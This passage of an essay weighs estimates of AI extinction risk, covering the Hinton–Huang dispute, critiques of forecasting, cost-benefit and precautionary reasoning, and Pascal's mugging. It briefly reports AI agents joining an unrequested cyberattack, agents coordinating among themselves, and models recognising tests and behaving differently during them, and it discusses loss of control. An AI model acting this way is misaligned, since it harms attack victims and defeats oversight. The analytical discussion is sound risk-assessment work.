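That admission resembles Huang's criticism of Hinton. In September 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang, whose company makes most of the specialised chips used for AI, about Hinton's estimate. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science", that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific, and that such predictions were hurtful. He worried, for example, that they would discourage young people from going to college. Constantin reports that Huang also said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

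Huang is right that no experiment or dataset yields the 10% figure. Hinton has also been notably wrong at least once. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could, but hospitals still needed radiologists ten years later. However, he spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most AI researchers doubted it, so it is an exaggeration to say that all his predictions have failed.

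Huang's own figure has the same weakness. "A 0% chance" of disaster is also a prediction, and a far more confident one than 10%. If nobody has the evidence to estimate the risk, Huang can't rule it out. Declining to give a number would have been easier to defend.

Hinton had already told CNN in August that estimates like this are a "wild guess", as Scribner notes. In October, Hinton told The Guardian that the figure was a way of pointing to a serious risk, like a 10% chance that a bus would crash, rather than a specific prediction. Hinton added that people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The Hugging Face break-in supports Hinton on this point and makes some of the early steps towards disaster more credible, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 2% or 20%.

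### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made a much more careful case against such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments using the results. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. They consider the ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic and find that each fails.

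Most estimates of risk rely on past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI doesn't have one. Other species have died out, and the industrial revolution transformed society, but neither fact helps much in estimating how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

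A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to a future loss of control. The power-seeking theorems come closest, but even Turner warns against using them to infer probabilities for trained networks.

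This leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that in the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on everyday events is almost no evidence of good judgement about very unlikely ones. They imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but their record would hardly ever look worse for it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better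 using the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability they gave to what happened.

That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if all of them were about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. So with effort, we can find out whether someone habitually exaggerates rare risks. But the result may not apply to AI, because a person could judge a thousand rare floods and bank failures perfectly and still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

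Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In parts of the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing.

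They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but leave the reasons aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. Who has the burden of proof doesn't affect how large the risk is. AI researchers have a reason to underestimate the danger, because their careers and fortunes depend on the technology being safe enough to sell. Nobody has measured whether the biases toward underestimating the risk are stronger than those toward overestimating it.

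One reader of the essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody acts to stop them, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 1% may think AI is fairly safe, or may think it is extremely dangerous but expect people to react in time. A government that relaxed because of the second kind of forecast would make it wrong. Bengio avoids some of this confusion by assuming no relevant change in society or regulation in his formula, and Williams's 70% has a similar condition. The AI Impacts question includes no such condition.

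### Bengio's defence

Bengio responds to this kind of criticism in a 2024 post on arguments against taking AI safety seriously, conceding that nobody has a quantitative model of future science and politics comparable to a climate model, so the only numbers available are subjective. Bengio would trust the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey "to some extent", as people trust economists' long-term predictions, but says that it isn't enough to drive policy alone. Still, Bengio thinks experts' intuitions are valuable because they draw on a great deal of knowledge that the experts can't easily put into words.

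There is less reason to trust AI researchers' predictions of human extinction than economists' predictions of growth. An economist who predicts growth over the next decade will eventually find out what happened, and can learn from being wrong. Intuition tends to be reliable in people who get this kind of feedback often, such as chess players and firefighters. No AI researcher has had feedback on a prediction of human extinction. The survey's answers also changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

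Bengio's better argument is that the case for concern doesn't depend on the survey. People can examine whether superintelligence is feasible, and whether it might acquire dangerous goals, without first agreeing on a percentage. Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unknown, it makes sense to investigate them, whereas a scenario that people have good reason to think nearly impossible might not be worth the trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the risk is very uncertain, but not that it is unlikely.

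### What the figures can support

The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. Respectable groups give estimates of 0.4%, 3% and 5%, well-informed individuals give estimates far above and below all of these, and there is no reliable method for choosing among them.

Breaking an estimate into steps is more useful because it shows what someone must believe to reach it. To get below 0.01% in Bengio's formula with P(A) at 90%, someone must believe, for example, that there is only a 1% chance of anyone giving a superhuman AI dangerous goals or instructions, and only a 1% chance that the defences would then fail. *The Economics of p(doom)* matches LeCun's estimate to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", in which several steps have a 1% probability. It is hard to be that confident after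 hundreds of AI agents joined a cyberattack nobody had asked for, unless, like LeCun, one expects future systems to work very differently from present ones.

Near-certainty of disaster is at least as hard to defend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9%. If disaster requires four steps like those in the five claims, an estimate that high requires an average probability of about 99.975% per step. The evidence on trained models, the physical advantages people start with and the difficulty of killing everyone are all reasons for far more doubt than that.

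The steps also help people update their estimates. Someone who put P(A) at 10% in 2023 and would now put it at 50% has to multiply their total by five, unless they have also become more confident about alignment or defences. They needn't believe either total is accurate, because an error in the other steps changes both by the same factor.

These figures are all too imprecise to support a policy that would be right if the risk were 5% but wrong if it were 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high.

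## How much caution does a small probability justify?

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Bengio reasons this way when he says that extinction, and lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracy, are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction*). Hinton similarly argues that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

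Boarding the bus isn't worth the risk, partly because the passenger can wait for another one. But a patient with a fatal illness might sensibly accept an operation with a 10% chance of death. Whether building superintelligence is more like the bus or the operation depends on what people would lose by not building it. The bus comparison is too mild in one respect, because a passenger chooses to board and risks only their own life, while a company building a superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who had no say.

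Neither remark establishes how large a risk must be before we should refuse it. Most people would refuse to board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing too, but they ride ordinary buses, which occasionally crash.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price hopes that the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) will become a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

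Price takes a safety standard from commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, and Price assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, and even LeCun's upper bound of 0.01% is 1,000 times higher.

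The comparison depends on what counts as a flight. If the whole development of superintelligence is one flight, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction in total. If each new model is a flight, and companies release 100 a year, the same limit would allow a 0.1% chance over a century.

It is also unclear how fast the acceptable probability of catastrophe should fall as the stakes rise. An airliner with 200 people aboard and a one in ten million chance of a crash that kills everyone has 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. To keep expected deaths that low with eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be no more than one in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology was that safe. The chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth next year is millions of times greater than one in 400 trillion.

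This would be absurd as a condition for allowing a technology, but Price's rule is about when people may *ignore* a risk. Price blurs the difference by moving directly from how much risk is acceptable to when a risk should be taken seriously. The rule is much more convincing as a test of when to take a risk seriously, because looking into a possible disaster needs very little justification, a good deal less than banning whatever might cause it.

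### What the engineers knew

Price's other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

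NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per shuttle flight. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. The chance of at least two disasters in that many flights was about 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

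So an organisation that wants to launch can be wrong about the danger by a factor of a thousand, which is a good reason not to leave the judgement to AI companies alone. But Hinton and Bengio can't be nearly as specific as the Thiokol engineers, who could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it. Price also acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree about the danger, and that in 1986 there were institutions whose job was to assess such a warning. Waiting for a warmer day would also have done NASA little harm, so the engineers didn't need to be sure of disaster to justify a delay.

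Price wrote the essay in response to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that those who want to dismiss the danger have the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. Emergency doctors follow the same logic when they keep many healthy people with chest pain under observation to avoid missing one heart attack.

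We can reconcile Price's position with that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because different actions require different amounts of evidence. A doctor needs only slight evidence to order a blood test but strong evidence to open someone's chest. Similarly, Price is right that we shouldn't dismiss the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable case for requiring strong evidence before imposing burdensome restrictions.

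### Safety limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators already set numerical limits for some dangerous technologies. American and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. For nuclear power, American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, the world's 400 or so reactors would have one such accident every 25 years.

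Those figures are hard to compare with the risk of extinction, because a damaged reactor core may not kill anyone. A more useful comparison is another American goal, that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. That limit is about one in two million a year. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.1% a year for everyone on Earth, or 2,000 times the limit. Even the superforecasters' median, at roughly 0.005% a year, is 100 times the limit.

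The comparison is fair in that both figures are one person's yearly chance of death from a technology that the person may not have chosen. It should make anyone uneasy about calling a risk of 1%, or even 0.1%, small. But regulators chose the nuclear goal knowing that engineers could design reactors to meet it and check whether they had. Engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, then calculate the chance that enough of them will fail together. They have no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AI will escape human control. Unlike a valve, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

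If regulators applied such a limit to superintelligence today, no developer could prove it had met the limit, so in practice it would be a ban until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, but they need to justify a ban, including its downsides, and can't simply rely on the authority of nuclear regulators.

### What is it worth to avoid a 1% risk?

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on saving lives, for instance when they consider a new safety rule for cars. To inform these decisions, economists study what people pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. American agencies use figures of about this size.

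At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person. The United States produces about $85,000 per person a year, so avoiding a 1% chance of extinction would be worth more than the country's entire annual output. This calculation leaves out future generations and people in other countries. It also applies the $10 million figure to a much larger risk than the ones it was estimated from. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk might not have $100,000 to avoid a risk 100 times larger.

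The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around this idea in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones claims only that people have been willing to pay a lot to reduce a risk of that size, not that this was the right amount.

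The model assumes that AI will be developed and poses a single risk of extinction, which is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and devoting the whole of one year's output to safety would remove half of that half. With ten years to act, the model recommends spending 15.8% of output *every year*. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

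| Assumption changed | Recommended share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The welfare of one future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

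These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to compare the value of the lives saved with one year of spending instead of ten. In the abstract of the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. Spending 1% for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile, but in Jones's main scenario the reduction would be less than half that.

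Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. Jones's assumptions about its effectiveness are guesses, and the first few billion dollars might achieve far more than the model predicts, because they could go to the cheapest and most promising measures. The value of success is much easier to estimate. For the 340 million people in the United States, cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $340 billion. A programme that achieved this for less would be worth funding, whether the total risk was 1% or 10%.

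### Paying for a specific list of measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a list of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and estimate that the United States could fund all of them for a decade for less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the measures would reduce the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

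The world will have fewer than nine billion people during that time, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because governments value future benefits less than immediate ones. The result is $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion would go to Americans who are already alive.

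With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But the most important assumption, that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine thousands of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the measures would fail the cautious version of the test.

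Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with only about $10 billion for AI. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Research on how to control AI could plausibly reduce the risk by that small amount, but the calculation does not show that any particular research programme would.

### What future generations add

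The calculations so far count only the deaths of everyone alive, but extinction would also prevent anyone who might have lived later from existing. If humanity survived for another million years with eight billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future people, or 12,500 for each person alive today. If losing each of those lives were as bad as a death, a one in a million chance of extinction would be equivalent to 100 million deaths.

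Many people reject this conclusion because they don't think never being born harms anyone. Shulman and Thornley worry instead that a government that accepted the argument could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Voters wouldn't tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce the risk almost as much.

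We can give future people some weight without letting their interests outweigh everything else. The last row of Jones's table counts the future as one generation the size of today's population, which nearly doubles the recommended spending. Concern for the future also makes extinction much worse than a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, because survivors could rebuild. And it gives people a reason to fear a permanent loss of control even if life stayed comfortable, a harm that the value of a statistical life doesn't measure at all.

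### Three rules for choosing

The economic arguments all use expected value, which requires probabilities. Some philosophers think that when nobody knows the probabilities, people should follow a rule called maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose building a superintelligence now is worth 100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it ends in disaster, while holding back is worth 80 for certain. Expected value favours holding back if the probability of disaster is above about 0.2%. Maximin favours holding back whatever the probability. It would do so even if holding back were worth only 1 and disaster had a one in a trillion chance.

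The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids such results by limiting when maximin applies. Gardiner's conditions, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), build on the work of John Rawls:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The worst outcome is one they could hardly accept.
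- The threat is realistic.

AI clearly meets the third condition, and the incidents of 2026 make it hard to deny that it meets the fourth. It comes close to meeting the first because estimates differ so widely. The second is the main difficulty because it depends on how much people value the gains from AI. Someone who expected only better phones might care little about the gains, but someone who expected a cure for cancer would care a great deal. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

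Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases in which they don't. That is fair, but people often know the probability roughly, for example that a risk is between 1% and 5%, and maximin ignores this information. It also helps little when every option has a terrible worst outcome. If a democracy held back from building advanced AI, a hostile power might use its own AI to conquer it, so anyone applying maximin would have to compare one disaster with another.

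In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for a less rigid rule, that people should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two reasons are compatible with using expected value, since they describe how people tend to apply it badly. In the example above, a government that suspected it was underestimating disasters might double the −10,000, which would lower its threshold from 0.2% to 0.1%.

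Sunstein doesn't say how much extra precaution to take, so the principle can't settle a dispute about a particular policy. But the 2024 paper suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against unknown chances of real catastrophe, including from AI, if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. This is less demanding than maximin, because a strong measure can reduce a danger without eliminating it.

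### No second chance

Constantin reports that Hinton told The Guardian, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." Aeroplanes became far safer because investigators studied crashes. People can't learn from extinction in that way, and anything they learned from a permanent loss of control would come too late to use. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving made the same point in the title of a 2026 essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

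Irreversibility makes it more valuable to wait for information. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Using it is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so using it now looks better than never using it. But suppose a year of tests would show for certain whether it was dangerous, and the delay would reduce the value of a safe system to 90. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, because people would use the system only if it passed.

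Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares such a precaution to buying a financial option, where an investor pays a small amount now for the right to decide later. Similarly, people who delay an AI system give up some of its benefits so that they can stop if the tests go badly.

The delay is useful only if people learn something from it. If the tests catch half of the dangerous systems, waiting is still better, at 60.5. If they catch fewer than about one in five, using the system at once is better. A pause in which nobody improved the tests would therefore be hard to justify on these grounds alone.

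Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a new treatment. But humanity could still develop the treatment later, whereas extinction would end all human projects. Small risks also accumulate when they are repeated. A civilisation that accepted a 1% risk of extinction each time it developed a powerful technology would have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 of them.

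### From taking a risk seriously to stopping

The precautionary principle is an ambiguous name for a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a grave harm likely. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers weak versions like this one sensible. Stronger versions would stop an activity until someone showed it was safe.

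Each response has its own threshold, which depends on how much it costs and how much it reduces the risk. The table counts only the lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each. The costs and the effects on the risk are invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $100 million | 1% | 0.0003% |
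| Compulsory safety tests and better security | $100 billion | 20% | 0.015% |
| Stopping development for ten years | $10 trillion | 80% | 0.37% |

Reading the arguments about the risk takes almost no effort, so even Price's one in ten million may be a high enough probability to justify it. The threshold for a halt is more than 1,000 times as high as the one for research. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% could therefore consistently support research and compulsory tests while opposing a halt.

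Hinton's own recommendations are closer to inspecting the bus before it leaves than to refusing to travel. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said in October 2026 that AI development won't stop, but that companies should have to prove their most advanced models safe before release, as drug companies do.

A 1% risk is far above the thresholds for research and testing, and would be even if the true costs were ten times those in the table. For these responses, Bengio's claim holds without any special principle about catastrophe. Stopping is much less clearly justified. A 1% risk is enough to justify it on the table's figures, but the threshold would rise to about 1.8% if the benefits forgone were worth $50 trillion instead of $10 trillion. If one country stopped alone and others carried on, it might remove only 5% of the risk, and the threshold would then be about 6% even if the benefits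 forgone were worth only $10 trillion.

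## Is this just Pascal's wager?

In the 17th century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer gives up something finite, such as time spent in church, but heaven would be worth an infinite amount. Even a tiny chance of heaven therefore gives belief the higher expected value, because a tiny fraction of infinity is still infinite. Critics of Hinton and Bengio accuse them of reasoning the same way, by naming a loss so great that its probability hardly matters.

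### From the wager to the mugging

The usual reply to Pascal is that other gods are possible too. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Once every belief has some chance of an infinite reward, expected value gives no reason to choose one over another.

The stakes in Yudkowsky's own example are finite. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. Each added arrow makes the number vastly larger: 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes.

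Calling the threat improbable doesn't help much. One standard method halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. If an extra arrow takes 8 bits, it divides the probability by 256. But going from one arrow to two multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion. Threats can therefore grow much faster than they become less likely, and an AI that calculated this way might give in to anyone who could write enough arrows. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he had no satisfactory explanation for refusing.

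In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger offers to repay the money 10 times over, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he finds larger promises less believable. So the mugger asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and would use them to keep *any* promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

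Pascal would have done better to hear the mugger's promise before naming a probability, because he could then have lowered the probability as the promise grew. But he would have had to lower it extremely fast, because each arrow added in the up-arrow notation Yudkowsky uses can make the promise vastly larger.

### Bengio's reply

Bengio denies that the case for caution rests on a tiny chance of an infinite loss, though he accepts that if extinction counted as one, people would have to act on any evidence at all. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, and "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory." The losses needn't be infinite either, because AI could do a great deal of harm without killing everyone. Decision theory usually deals with cases like this, where the evidence is real and the loss is finite but unacceptable. Bengio also points to serious arguments in the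 scientific literature, whereas Bostrom's mugger can offer no better evidence than his appearance.

This is a good answer to the charge as critics usually make it, and it doesn't depend on trusting the survey. The superforecasters' 0.38% isn't tiny in the relevant sense either. Even at 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the expected death toll among people now alive is 800,000. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post that tries to solve Yudkowsky's puzzle, complains that people have started to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and huge stakes, which would include the argument for buying fire insurance.

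### The difference one action makes

Bengio's reply doesn't answer a better objection. Nobody can choose to eliminate the 5% risk of disaster. A donor, a researcher or a government can only choose whether to take a particular action, which may change that risk by only a minute amount.

Suppose an action would cut a 5% risk of extinction by one millionth of itself. The risk falls by

0.05 × 0.000001 = 0.00000005

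or 5 in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 400 lives in expectation. But there is only one chance in 20 million that the action saves anyone, so whoever pays for it will almost certainly have wasted the money.

If the action costs $1 million, it costs $2,500 per expected life saved. That is less than the $3,710 needed to prevent a young child's death with malaria nets, according to a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites. Even if the action cost $1 billion, the cost per expected life saved would be $2.5 million, well below the $10 million that American agencies use to value a life.

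People often act on probabilities this small. An American's chance of dying in a car on a ten-mile trip is roughly one in ten million, and a seat belt about halves it, the same reduction as in the example. The chance of making a difference is even smaller for voting, which EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses as a comparison. Statisticians have estimated an average American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election at about one in 60 million. If the better candidate would be worth $500 to each of 340 million people, the vote is worth about $2,800 to the country.

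*Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies sacrifices for every one-in-a-million chance of a large payoff. Wearing a belt on every trip reduces a cumulative risk that is not tiny, whereas the chance in a one-off gamble does not accumulate. Over 50,000 trips, a driver's risk of death is about 0.5%, and wearing a belt halves it.

One researcher's work on AI safety can have a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe. If 1,000 researchers together removed a tenth of a 5% risk, they would lower it by half a percentage point. That would be a large achievement, but each researcher's average contribution would be a reduction of one in 200,000. Wearing a seat belt on a single trip also has a small chance of saving a life, though the comparison isn't perfect. Seat belts have prevented deaths in many thousands of crashes, so we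 know how well they work. Humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once, so we have no similar record of how much a researcher contributes.

### When future people carry the whole sum

Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. This mugger's argument requires only plausible facts about the long-term future and a minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's survival, with no appeal to magic.

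Suppose that buying the pint lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10²⁰, and that humanity would have 10²⁴ descendants if it survived and spread to other stars. Buying the pint would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, but less than one ten-billionth of a life if we count only people alive today.

A useful check on any argument of this kind is to leave out the distant future and see whether the action is still worthwhile. The $1 million action passes easily, but the pint doesn't. An action that fails may still be worthwhile, since future people may matter a great deal, but the argument for it relies on the same combination of a tiny probability and a vast number that the mugger exploits.

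Thorstad, who is sceptical of many arguments about existential risk, thinks these vast numbers are usually wrong anyway. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If each century is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20% every century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that to 4.1. If the risk is 1% every century, the future is worth 99 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that to 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. Whatever the risk is, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so even removing all of it is worth no more than one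 century.

In this model, cutting the risk by one millionth is worth about 53 minutes of humanity's existence. If the population stays at eight billion and each person lives 80 years, that is 10,000 lifetimes. If we instead assume that humanity will last another million years unless AI destroys it, the same reduction is worth five million lifetimes. Most of that larger figure comes from ignoring everything else that could kill us. To have even a 10% chance of lasting a million years, humanity would have to keep its average extinction risk below about 0.023% per century.

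The conclusion changes if this century is unusually dangerous. If the risk is 5% now but would fall to 0.01% per century afterwards, the value of getting through the dangerous period rises back to about five million lifetimes. Some people expect a safe superintelligence to reduce other risks in this way. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall. This dispute is only about future people, so it doesn't affect the 400 expected lives among people already alive.

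### The devil's tickets

A policy of never gambling on tiny probabilities is harder to maintain than it looks, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at 99.8%. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

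Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that all the trades are worth making. Others call such a theory fanatical. A timid theory implies that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timidity has strange results, even though it sounds like common sense. The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how valuable anything can be. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life comes close to the limit, and that a coin toss will give you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A timid person might refuse to increase the happy years to 10⁸⁰ if it added one second to the misery on tails. If the limit applies to the whole universe, good things that had already happened in distant galaxies could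 also make helping people on Earth matter less.

Recklessness is just as hard to accept. A reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a utopia but instead spend nearly all their resources looking for an infinite payoff they are almost certain is impossible.

Wilkinson accepts the fanatical answer for moral decisions. On this view, however small the chance of winning a gamble, a large enough finite prize makes it better than any given benefit you could have for certain. It could therefore be right to let someone die of malaria and spend the $2,000 that would have saved them on research with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making vast numbers of happy lives possible in the distant future.

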